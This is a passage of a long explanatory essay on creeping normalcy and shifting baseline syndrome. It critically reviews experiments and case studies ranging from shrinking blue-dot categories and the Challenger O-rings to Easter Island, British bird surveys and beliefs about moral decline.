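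The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, when they instructed students to be consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent. A sudden drop in the number of blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one, so a failure to notice slow change, as with the chimney, can't explain the result.

Judgements of harm shifted in a similar way. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As the threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A typical ambiguous proposal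 was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

Here the baseline moves as things improve, as in Pauly's example of smoking. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who succeed in reducing a social problem may not realise it, because they begin to count milder cases. They think this may be one reason why most people believe the world is getting worse. Widening a category can be reasonable. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas is right to accept speckled ones as ripe, and a society that has dealt with its worst abuses may have good reason to turn to lesser ones. But it is a mistake to compare the number of cases under the wider definition with the number under the old one and conclude that nothing has improved.

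For a decline, the reverse effect matters more. As serious harms become common, people could plausibly stop counting the milder ones. One of the seven experiments, with 22 students, tested this direction by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of them. Those students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. Levari and colleagues didn't repeat this with the faces or the proposals, so the paper's direct evidence for the reverse effect is only about colours.

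Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that this shift depends on feedback. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, participants called more borderline dots blue as blue dots became rarer, as the Harvard students had done. When the computer told them after every dot whether they were right, they did the opposite and called fewer dots blue. Airport screeners and radiologists make a similar error, tending to miss weapons and tumours when these are rare.

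Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are pressing the "blue" button less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and correct for it. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are false alarms and become more cautious. If so, the original result may depend more on how often people expected to press "blue" than on how the dots looked. It would then be a weaker guide to how people judge harm in ordinary life, where they have no reason to expect half of all cases to be harmful.

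The effect sometimes lasted after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback did not loosen their definition later in the same session. Such feedback requires someone who already knows the right answer. The experimenters knew it for dots and shapes because they set the boundary themselves, but people would first have to agree on what counts as normal for a river or a climate.

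## How a series of small steps comes to be accepted

A decline can stay hidden even from someone whose idea of normal never changes, because good and bad years come in no obvious order. This is central to Jared Diamond's account of creeping normalcy. His talk *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, on the themes of *Collapse*, gave three reasons why a society may fail to perceive a problem it already has. Some problems are invisible, like the loss of nutrients from soil. Sometimes the people in charge live too far away to see what is happening. More often, he thought, wide fluctuations conceal a slow trend. He said politicians already called such trends "creeping normalcy".

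Slowness and fluctuation make decline hard to notice in different ways. Slowness is enough on its own to lower the standard of anyone who judges by recent years. Fluctuation makes it hard to tell that there is a trend at all. EBSCO's reference entry *Collapse (book)* illustrates slowness with the gradually worsening climate of Norse Greenland, and fluctuation with the intermittent droughts that hit the Maya.

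### How long a trend stays hidden

The grandfather on the Murray lost about 2% of his catch a year, with swings of about 30%. If we assume for simplicity that he loses 2% of his original catch every year, and that 30% is the standard deviation of the random scatter around that straight line, the scatter is 15 times the yearly trend. Any given season is then worse than the one before only about 52% of the time, and worse than the one ten seasons earlier only 68% of the time.

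He would do better to write down every catch and fit a straight line to the figures. With *n* years of records, the uncertainty in the slope of that line is:

standard error of slope = scatter × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

A common rule of thumb is to believe in a trend once it is at least twice its standard error. Setting the slope equal to two standard errors gives:

*n*(*n*² − 1) = 48 × (scatter / yearly trend)²

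With a ratio of 15, the right-hand side is 10,800 and *n* is about 22. If the grandfather began keeping careful notes in 1880, he would have the evidence around 1901, when his catch had already fallen by 42%.

The table keeps the scatter at 30% of the original catch and varies the speed of the decline.

| Yearly loss (share of original catch) | Scatter divided by trend | Years of records needed | Loss by then |
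|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 | 11 | 60% |
| 2% | 15 | 22 | 42% |
| 1% | 30 | 35 | 34% |
| 0.5% | 60 | 56 | 28% |

A slower decline takes longer to detect, though less has been lost by the time it is detected. But 35 or 56 years is longer than most people fish. At a decline of 1% a year, a fisherman could keep perfect records for a 30-year career and retire without good evidence of the decline, and his successor would start again without those records.

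After 22 years, when the true slope equals two standard errors, random scatter will still push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. Raising the chance of passing it to 80% takes about 28 years. Wet and dry years also tend to come in runs, which lengthens the wait. But a fisherman who knows that catches follow the height of the river can allow for that, and if doing so halved the scatter, he would need only about 14 years instead of 22.

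Diamond's own example was global warming. He imagined a trend of 0.17 degrees a year, with successive summers warmer or cooler by one to five degrees. His figures imply a scatter of about 2.3 degrees, or 14 times the yearly trend, so the wait would be about 21 years. The planet has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade, so his rate is nearly ten times too high, but local temperatures also swing by less than he supposed. The wait is about 24 years with the values used earlier for American weather, which were 0.03°C of warming a year and swings of half a degree.

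The calculation shows when a careful observer could detect a trend. Most people keep no records, so they will usually take longer, and they may never notice if their idea of a normal year shifts with the trend.

### Summer snow in Montana

In *Collapse*, Diamond illustrates landscape amnesia with an example from his own life. As a teenager he spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin, and he remembered a band of snow on the surrounding mountains even in midsummer. When he returned in 1998, he was shocked to find the band almost gone. His friends who lived there were less aware of the change. He explains that they were unconsciously comparing each summer with the previous few, whereas he had missed the summers in between and could only compare 1998 with the 1950s.

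The explanation fits what Moore and colleagues later found about Americans' reactions to the weather, but Diamond's story is weak evidence by itself. He was relying on his memory of two summers more than 40 years earlier, which may have been unusually snowy. He also had a stronger reason than his friends to think about the 1950s, because he had just returned to a place he knew from his youth.

Elsewhere in Montana, photographs allow a comparison that doesn't depend on memory. NASA Earth Observatory describes a 1914 picture of Glacier National Park in which the Blackfoot and Jackson glaciers run together. By 2009 they had retreated into separate valleys. The US Geological Survey has re-photographed more than twenty of the park's glaciers since 1997. The glaciers lost an average of about 40% of their area between 1966 and 2015, or about 1% a year. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the loss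 mostly follows warming over decades and depends much less on the weather in any one year. The photographs confirm that the ice went slowly, but they don't show how much ice local people considered normal.

### Agreeing to every step

Diamond's friends couldn't object to the snow disappearing because they hadn't noticed it, but the person who watches the authorities license ten more boats every year sees each increase and still doesn't object. Two well-known arguments explain how people could knowingly accept each step and still end up with a result they would have refused.

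The philosopher Warren Quinn put forward the first, which involves only one person. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. According to the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. Settings far apart feel very different, and the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try all the settings, and he must then choose whether to stay where he is or move up by one. He can never move back down. Each move up earns him $10,000, according to a report in The Varsity (2009) on a seminar about the puzzle.

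Each week, taking the money seems sensible because the next setting feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are intransitive, meaning that they can't be ranked in a single order from best to worst.

Quinn thought the predicament was common. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him comparing it to eating, smoking and idleness, where one more bite or puff makes no difference but a great many do.

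The self-torturer has no amnesia, because he tries setting 0 every week and knows exactly what he has given up. His baseline never shifts. Creeping normalcy in the popular sense, a large change accepted in small steps, can therefore happen without a shifted baseline.

The argument assumes that each step is worth taking, which is open to question. Suppose we could put a price on the extra pain of each step and add up the prices. He would pay more than $10 million to undo all thousand steps, so the average price must be more than $10,000, and at least one step must not be worth taking. The puzzle remains only if the harm of the steps doesn't add up in this way.

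Two settings that seem the same side by side may still differ, though Quinn's defenders can say that pain is just what a person feels, so a step the man can't feel adds no pain. Perhaps he can't tell 400 from either 380 or 401, but can tell 401 from 380. That would be a sign that something changed between 400 and 401. He might stop in time if he paid attention to such signs, so his problem would look more like a failure to notice.

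Quinn's own advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But if the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 200, he will still prefer 201 when he gets there, and on the usual theory of rational choice he shouldn't turn down something he prefers. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. An arbitrary limit is easy to argue with because nothing special happens at 200, and anyone who defends a cap on fishing boats meets the same objection every year.

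Unlike the electrical device, a fish stock may have a threshold below which it stops recovering, in which case one of the licences does enormous harm, though nobody knows which. Suppose a collapse would cost $5 million and each of the next 100 licences has a 1% chance of causing it. Each licence then has an expected cost of $50,000. If a licence brings in less than that, the authorities should refuse even the first, and they can't justify granting it by saying that one boat makes no difference.

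### When nobody makes the large decision

The economist Alfred Kahn wrote about many people's choices rather than one person's. The end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, prompted his 1966 essay on "the tyranny of small decisions". The railway was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. But on ordinary days people drove, flew or took the bus, so the railway didn't earn enough to keep running passenger trains.

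A traveller who drives on a sunny day is choosing how to make one trip, but her choice also helps determine whether there will be a train in the next snowstorm. In the essay, quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argues that a hundred consumers might have voted against the large outcome that their small individual choices produced. He thought consumers could suffer because they only get to decide such narrow questions.

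Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, each of whom would pay $30 a year to have a train available in bad weather, and the railway loses $20,000 a year. Together the residents value the service at $30,000, so closing it is a mistake, even though every resident was right to drive on sunny days. If they would pay only $10 each, the total is $10,000 and the railway should close. The residents could make exactly the same travel choices in both cases, so a long list of small decisions doesn't show that people got an outcome they didn't want. To show that, someone has to find out what they would have chosen if asked about the outcome itself.

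Kahn's remedy was to ask people to choose from the full range of feasible alternatives, presented together. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises the remedy this way, says that markets do not do this and governments often fail to. A person in the position Quinn describes could in principle rescue himself by deciding to stop, but an Ithaca resident who bought a train ticket every day would have spent a lot of money without saving the service.

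Neither argument requires people's standards to drift, but drifting standards would make both problems worse. After enough years without a train, people may stop thinking of it as something a town could have, and then nobody will propose the vote.

### Jars of pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments in which people accepted gradual misconduct more readily than sudden misconduct. Many people have cited the result, but Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result.

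The design would still be a reasonable way to study the question. In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of how much money was in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw the same estimates of about $14 for six rounds.

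Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so they earned more by approving larger ones. But the computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate too far from the true amount. Approving a $14 estimate they knew was false therefore earned them 56 cents but carried an expected fine of 50 cents, which left them almost no reason to do it.

The later experiments changed the incentives or the task. This is how often people approved the inflated estimates, according to the paper:

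| Experiment | Participants | What approvers were paid for | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

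In the second experiment, participants stopped approving estimates after 12 rounds and made their own estimates of the jar's contents, for which they were paid according to accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. If that result were sound, it would mean that the gradual group had partly come to believe the inflated figures, and so had misjudged the value of the pennies rather than tolerated a lie.

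This is a weakness of the design even without the failed replication. Few people know what $10 in pennies looks like, so participants might reasonably learn from the estimates they see. Gino and Bazerman did have 36 other people rate the estimates, and that group thought the less accurate ones were less ethical. But an auditor who signs false accounts usually knows the rules much better than the participants knew how much money was in the jar.

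Separately, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) alleged in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that four other papers Gino had co-authored contained fraudulent data. She denies it. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. The judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, the disputed papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the penny paper is not among them. However, Bazerman said on Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four penny experiments,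 and that he has never had the raw data. Because a replication failed and there are no data to check, the percentages in the table should carry very little weight.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, proposed that people justify their own misconduct more easily when each offence is only a little worse than the last. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that the team found in four experiments that people cheated more when the misdeeds were small and easy to justify. This supports part of Gino and Bazerman's idea, but it concerns excuses people make for themselves, and someone watching a colleague or a government has less need of an excuse.

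Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, quotes a soldier who served at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq. She was appalled the first time she saw prisoners humiliated. Then she saw something worse, and "it seems like the day before was not so bad." She noticed what was happening, but each new abuse made the earlier ones seem milder. This is one person's recollection, and she may have had other reasons to play down what she first saw.

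### Accepting damage to the space shuttle

Organisations can also lower a standard while keeping complete records of what they are doing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She called the process the "normalization of deviance".

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the engineers had designed the joints assuming that hot gas would never touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose even more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. More rings came back damaged over the next few years. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far,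 gas blew past the first ring in a joint. On a flight that April, it burned through a joint's first ring and damaged the second. NASA then put a formal constraint on further launches because of the joints, but waived it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had blamed the disaster on managers who knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. The procedures required engineers to analyse each anomaly and justify flying again, and they did so every time. Once they had accepted a certain amount of damage, they came to see it as normal and compared the next case with it instead of with the original design.

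Their reasoning had some basis in test results as well as past flights. A safe flight is evidence that the next will be safe, but only weak evidence. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.95^24 ≈ 0.29). Those 24 successes therefore couldn't rule out a risk that almost nobody would have accepted at the start.

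Some people also remembered the original standard. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in a memo six months before the disaster that people could die if the joints failed. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan's critics can argue that the managers made a deliberate decision under pressure that night. She replies that the engineers had certified the joint as safe enough for years, so when they wanted to stop the launch, they had trouble meeting the standard of proof that everyone was used to.

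Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, so it can't show how often accepting small deviations leads to one. Engineers everywhere accept minor departures from a design, and most of these cases are never written about. After the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the craft in much the same way. That suggests the pattern can recur, but it doesn't independently confirm her theory, because Vaughan helped write the investigators' report.

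### The last palm on Easter Island

Diamond's most famous example, Easter Island, is also his most disputed. Polynesian settlers found the island covered in palm forest, which was gone by the time Europeans arrived in 1722. In *Collapse*, Diamond argues that the islanders felled the trees for gardens, firewood, canoes and moving their giant statues. He thought that 15,000 people or more had once lived on the island, and that losing the trees led to hunger, war and a steep fall in population before any European came.

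He had already asked in a 1995 magazine article how anyone could have cut down the last palm. He argued that nobody faced such a choice, because the forest shrank over decades. In his account, the big trees went first, and by the end the remaining palms were small and no longer important to anyone. Old people's stories about a great forest would have meant little to the young, and whoever cleared the last sapling would hardly have noticed.

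The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo reject much of this history. In *Late Colonization of Easter Island* (2006), they dated the settlement to about 1200, several centuries later than many researchers had believed. They argue that rats that came with the settlers ate the palm nuts and kept the forest from growing back. They also think the population was always small and collapsed only after European contact, because of disease and the slave raids of the 1860s.

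Recent studies support their account of the island's population. Dylan Davis and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where people grew crops among stones, and found that the gardens covered far less land than earlier estimates had assumed. They concluded that the gardens could have supported about 3,000 people. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the DNA of 15 islanders who lived after about 1670. The DNA was consistent with steady population growth until European contact, and inconsistent with a severe crash in the 1600s. A milder decline would be harder to rule out this way.

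The rats' role in the deforestation is less certain. Diamond has replied that rats also reached many Pacific islands that kept their forests. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork (2010), in *Humans, climate or introduced rats*, reported burnt palm stumps and found that rats had gnawed only a small share of the surviving nuts, so people evidently cleared a good deal of the forest. People may have felled the old trees while rats ate the seeds that would have replaced them.

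The cause of the forest's loss matters for creeping normalcy because it affects what the islanders could have noticed. They would have known they were cutting down trees, but if rats were eating the seeds, they might have kept felling at a rate the forest had once been able to replace, without knowing that it no longer could. And if the population kept growing without the palms, the loss may have mattered less to the islanders than Diamond supposed. Nobody recorded what they thought while the forest was shrinking, so Diamond's explanation, which he introduced with the words "I suspect", remains a guess about their thinking, even if he was right about what happened to the trees.

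### The frog

The other famous illustration is the false story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in a slowly heating pan until it dies. A frog that lands in boiling water will probably die or be too badly hurt to jump. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians respond to temperature, explained that a frog in slowly heating water becomes restless and tries to get out.

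The story may have come from 19th-century physiology. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, a German researcher, heated frogs in water while looking for the seat of the soul. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed put, while an intact one tried to escape once the water reached about 25°C. A few years later, two other experimenters reported that even intact frogs would stay if the water was heated slowly enough. Hutchison's observations contradict that as a general claim.

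Like Moore and colleagues, Gino and Bazerman used the boiling frog as a metaphor, in their case for auditors who overlook a client's gradual slide into fraud. The metaphor is harmless, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way, and real frogs notice the heat in time to escape.

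## How a shifted baseline is told apart from faulty memory

When old and young people disagree about the past, either may be wrong. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found that old fishermen in the Gulf of California named far more depleted species than young ones did. Generational amnesia would produce that gap, but so would a memory illusion, if nostalgia led the old fishermen to remember more fish than there were.

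In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and three colleagues proposed two conditions for telling a shifted baseline from faulty memory. The natural system must have changed, and what people perceive must be consistent with biological data from another source. In *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), a thesis that Papworth supervised, Jones reviewed the research against these conditions and concluded that most of it does not meet them.

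A person with amnesia is by definition wrong about the past, so researchers check whether people are right about the present to rule out those who know nothing about the subject. To show generational amnesia, they need people of all ages to be right about the present, and the older or more experienced ones to be more accurate about how things have changed. To show personal amnesia, they need people who are right about the present but believe the past was the same, whatever their age.

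### Five possible results

Papworth and colleagues set out the possible results in a grid. Suppose 5 pairs of starlings nest in a village now, and a researcher asks villagers how many pairs nest there now and how many did 20 years ago.

| Starlings 20 years ago | What villagers say | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | Older residents say 20 then and 5 now; younger ones say 5 and 5 | Generational amnesia |
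| 20 pairs | Residents of all ages say 5 and 5 | Personal amnesia |
| 20 pairs | Residents say 20 and 20 | Change blindness |
| 5 pairs | Older residents say 20 then and 5 now; younger ones say 5 and 5 | Memory illusion |
| 5 pairs | Residents of all ages say 5 and 5 | Accurate static perception |

The villagers give the same answers under generational amnesia as under a memory illusion, and the same answers if they all have personal amnesia as if they are all correct. Only a starling count from 20 years ago can distinguish the two possibilities in each pair.

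Change blindness has a narrower meaning here than in the laboratory. Villagers who answer 20 for both the past and the present remember the past accurately but haven't updated their view of the present.

### Hunters and villagers

Papworth and colleagues tried the test on three sets of interviews. Two were with hunters in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea about the animals they hunted for meat. Nobody had adequate data on how those animal populations had changed, so the hunters' accounts couldn't pass the test, however plausible they were.

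The remaining case was the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton, where bird counts were available. The researchers asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds there in 2006 and 20 years earlier. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), the correct answers were wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier period, and wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006.

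Older residents were better than younger ones at naming the earlier birds but no better at naming the current ones. Generational amnesia predicts this pattern, which is also evidence against the idea that older residents simply knew more about birds. It doesn't fully rule that out, because most people can probably name the most common local birds, and a harder question about current birds might have shown a difference.

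The evidence for personal amnesia is weaker. People who thought nothing had changed tended to name the birds that are common now rather than those that were more common in the past. But the two correct lists differ by only one bird, so a resident who gave the 2006 list for both dates would have been right about two of the three earlier birds. Some of these people may have had nothing to forget, because they had lived elsewhere or never paid attention to birds. If so, they were guessing that the past resembled the present, which was mostly true of the common birds in Cherry Burton.

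The researchers also asked whether four species had become more or less common. House sparrows and starlings had declined over the 20 years, while wood pigeons and blue tits had increased. According to the press release, older people judged the trends more accurately for every species except the blue tit. But age is only a rough guide to experience, because an older person who moved to the village last year has had little time to observe its birds.

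Papworth and colleagues acknowledged that age and experience can be hard to separate. Jones adds that their study covered a small area and used a short run of bird data, which limited its statistical power and the number of explanations it could compare.

Even so, the Cherry Burton study came closer to a proper test than many later ones. Jones criticises a 2020 study of coral reef scientists in Florida that sensibly measured experience in hours of diving, but relied on the scientists' own testimony as evidence that the reefs had changed. If their memories were wrong, the evidence used to check them would be wrong too.

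### Older people have watched for longer

The trouble with age and experience goes beyond one village. Suppose that starlings decline by 3% a year and that every villager has a perfect memory. A researcher asks each of them how far the birds have declined since he or she arrived. The correct answer is:

loss since arrival = 1 − 0.97^(years in the village)

Someone who arrived 10 years ago should report a loss of 26%, someone who arrived 20 years ago 46%, and someone who arrived 40 years ago 70%. The last figure is nearly three times the first, although nobody has forgotten or misjudged anything. A researcher could easily mistake these differences for evidence of generational amnesia.

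One remedy is to convert each answer into a yearly rate, which here is 3% for everyone. If the resident of 40 years had reported a loss of only 46%, her yearly rate would be about 1.5%, and we might reasonably suspect that she had forgotten much of the decline.

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) made this kind of correction in *The illusion of moral decline*, a study of beliefs about morality. They asked 347 Americans how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2020, in the year the participant turned 20, and in the year the participant was born. Older participants reported a bigger decline since their birth, but when the researchers divided each person's reported decline by their age, older and younger participants no longer differed.

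Equal yearly rates don't prove that people are right, because people who share a false belief also agree with one another. Mastroianni and Gilbert think this happened with morality.

Another remedy is to ask everyone about the same period, as Ainsworth did in Mexico and Papworth and colleagues did in Yorkshire. But a newcomer who gives the wrong answer about 1986 may lack information about that year. Her error is generational amnesia only if she also takes the conditions she first met as normal. A newcomer who says "I don't know, I wasn't here" has no such baseline, but researchers who push her to guess may record one anyway.

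### Ten British birds

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, repeated the Yorkshire test on a larger scale. They gave 330 people online questionnaires about ten bird species. They concentrated on south-east England because volunteer bird counts are denser there than anywhere else in Britain. Their bird records ran from 1966 to 2017.

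The design partly deals with the problem of exposure. The researchers compared participants' views of how common each species was, relative to the others, with bird records for the present and for the year the participant was 18. A 25-year-old therefore had to think back seven years and a 68-year-old had to think back 50. The older participants' views of the past agreed better with the records, even though their memories were less fresh and the birds had had more time to change.

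It is less clear that age itself was the reason. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), participants' understanding of population trends was more strongly associated with the ability to recognise species by sight than with age. People who can't tell two birds apart are unlikely to know which has declined, however long they have lived. Participants said they had learned about the trends from personal experience or books, so people born too late to see the birds themselves can still gain at least some of this knowledge.

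Older participants were also more likely to think that three declining species needed conservation action. This fits the idea that a shifted baseline reduces concern, though older people might have other reasons to worry about garden birds.

The same team did not find the effect among people who run British nature reserves. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth found that more experienced managers did not differ significantly from less experienced ones in how they perceived six bird species. A small sample can miss a real effect, especially if the people in it have all seen similar amounts of change. In her thesis, Jones calculated that a sample with a restricted range of experience may need to be up to 45% larger to detect the same relationship. But she also calculated that any effect a larger group of managers might have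 revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

The bird records have weaknesses of their own. The surveyors changed their methods after 1994, and the number of volunteers varies by place and year. A regional trend may also differ from what happened in one garden, so someone whose memory disagrees with the records could still be right about the starlings on her own lawn.

### A river that lost its fish and got many of them back

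Most research on the syndrome concerns decline, but *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) examines Qunli New Town, where nature declined and then partly recovered. This district of Harbin, on the Songhua River in north-east China, replaced a mostly rural old town during a development scheme in the 2000s. To compensate for the damage, the authorities restored wetlands and cleaned up the river.

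Official documents record 79 fish species in the river in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000. By 2020, with cleaner water and restocking, there were 64. These are only four counts in about 50 years. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the information is limited, but it was the best they could get.

When a river recovers, the right answer about how it has changed depends on when a person started watching. Someone who has known the river since the 1970s should say that it lost more than half its species and then regained many of them, but still has 15 fewer than at the start. Someone who arrived in 2015 should say that it has improved. The researchers therefore judged people's answers according to whether their experience began before or after 2009, which they took as the start of the recovery.

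The researchers first interviewed 42 people in the streets and parks, then analysed 1,018 responses to an online survey. Most respondents were right about how green space, water quality and fish species had changed. How much people knew depended on how long they had known the area, and age made no significant difference. In their model, a person who came to know the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would score about 16% lower on a quiz about its past and present, and about 21% lower on the questions about conditions before the development.

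People also tended to say that nature had improved. Gao and colleagues classed this answer as personal amnesia when it came from people who had known the area before 2009. The label doesn't fit very well, because in Papworth's grid a person with personal amnesia thinks the past was the same as the present, whereas these people thought it was worse. Someone who arrived in 2005 would have first seen the river near its low point, and would have good reason to say that it had improved.

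Gao and colleagues divided the causes of misperception into errors of omission, in which information never gets in or gets lost, and errors of commission, in which people believe something false. These are the rates they report:

| Type of error | What respondents reported or got wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Were newcomers with little experience of local nature | 34% |
| Omission | Paid little attention to nature on their visits | 32% |
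| Omission | Didn't know enough to identify what they saw | 31% |
| Omission | Had no good source of information | 25% |
| Omission | Were too busy to experience nature carefully | 20% |
| Omission | Had known something but couldn't remember it | 16% |
| Omission | Had no interest in local nature | 5% |
| Commission | Picked the wrong year for the start of a wetland's restoration | 48% |
| Commission | Were unsure about things they had learned earlier | 37% |
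| Commission | Claimed to know the area very well but were wrong about its present state | 16% |
| Commission | Claimed to know the area very well but were wrong about its past state | 12% |

Many more people said they had arrived too late, hadn't been paying attention or couldn't identify what they were looking at than said they had forgotten. If they are right, "amnesia" is a misleading name for much of the problem, because these people never had the knowledge to lose.

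These rates should be treated with caution, though, because the categories overlap and the survey asked people to give their own reasons for feeling uncertain. People are poor judges of what they have forgotten, so 16% may be too low. Some of the errors of commission are also doubtful. The researchers treat a wrong date for the wetland as a failure of memory, but a person who moved in later may have been unsure of what they had learned and guessed, without believing the wrong date.

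The interviews include clearer examples. A 70-year-old woman described a vast area of lavender in one of the wetlands, but the plants were sage. A 55-year-old electrician said the city had developed the site because it had always been empty, with no nature and no people. In fact it had held a large marsh, farmland, fishponds and several communities.

People who had lived in the old town or visited it often knew less about the new town's present environment. An 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at the pumping plant told the interviewer that he no longer had any reason to go there. He has a good memory of a place that no longer exists, and he is at risk of change blindness in Papworth's sense.

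Gao and colleagues count change blindness and memory illusions as parts of shifting baseline syndrome, while Papworth and colleagues keep them separate. Keeping them separate is more useful here because the engineer could correct his error by going for a walk, while a newcomer who wants to know about the old marsh needs a record or someone who remembers it.

### A decline that probably didn't happen

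In the cases so far, the older or more experienced person has usually been the better witness, but Mastroianni and Gilbert's work on morality gives a reason not to assume this. They collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, which pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had got worse, and the share who said so was about the same in every decade. In surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries, most respondents said the same on 86% of the questions.

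If morality had been falling for 70 years, people's descriptions of the present should have become gloomier. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore looked at 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, answered by about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers.

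If people judge their neighbours against a recent average, as adaptation-level theory suggests, they will keep calling them fairly honest however dishonest everyone becomes. A shifted baseline would therefore produce steady answers even during a real decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert raise this objection themselves, with the example of Los Angeles residents who call the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022.

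They reply that most of the questions concerned specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had been mugged in the past 12 months or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The meanings of "stranger" and "queue" presumably haven't changed much. It's a good reply, but it's weaker for a question like whether people treated you with respect yesterday, since standards for respect might change.

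Laboratory games, though a narrow test of morality, support the same conclusion without relying on survey answers. Since the 1950s, researchers have run games in which players choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. As Mastroianni explained in PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023), cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. When he and Gilbert paid participants a bonus for estimating the change correctly, the participants thought it had fallen by about 10 points.

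Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together create the illusion of moral decline. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, partly because the media concentrate on bad behaviour, and this makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

This explanation makes two predictions that they tested. People should see less decline among those they know personally, about whom they mostly hear good things. Indeed, 283 participants thought on average that the individuals they had known since 2005 had become slightly better by 2020. People should also see less decline in periods they can't remember. In another experiment, 387 participants rated people's morality on a seven-point scale for several dates:

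| Date | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| 20 years after birth | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

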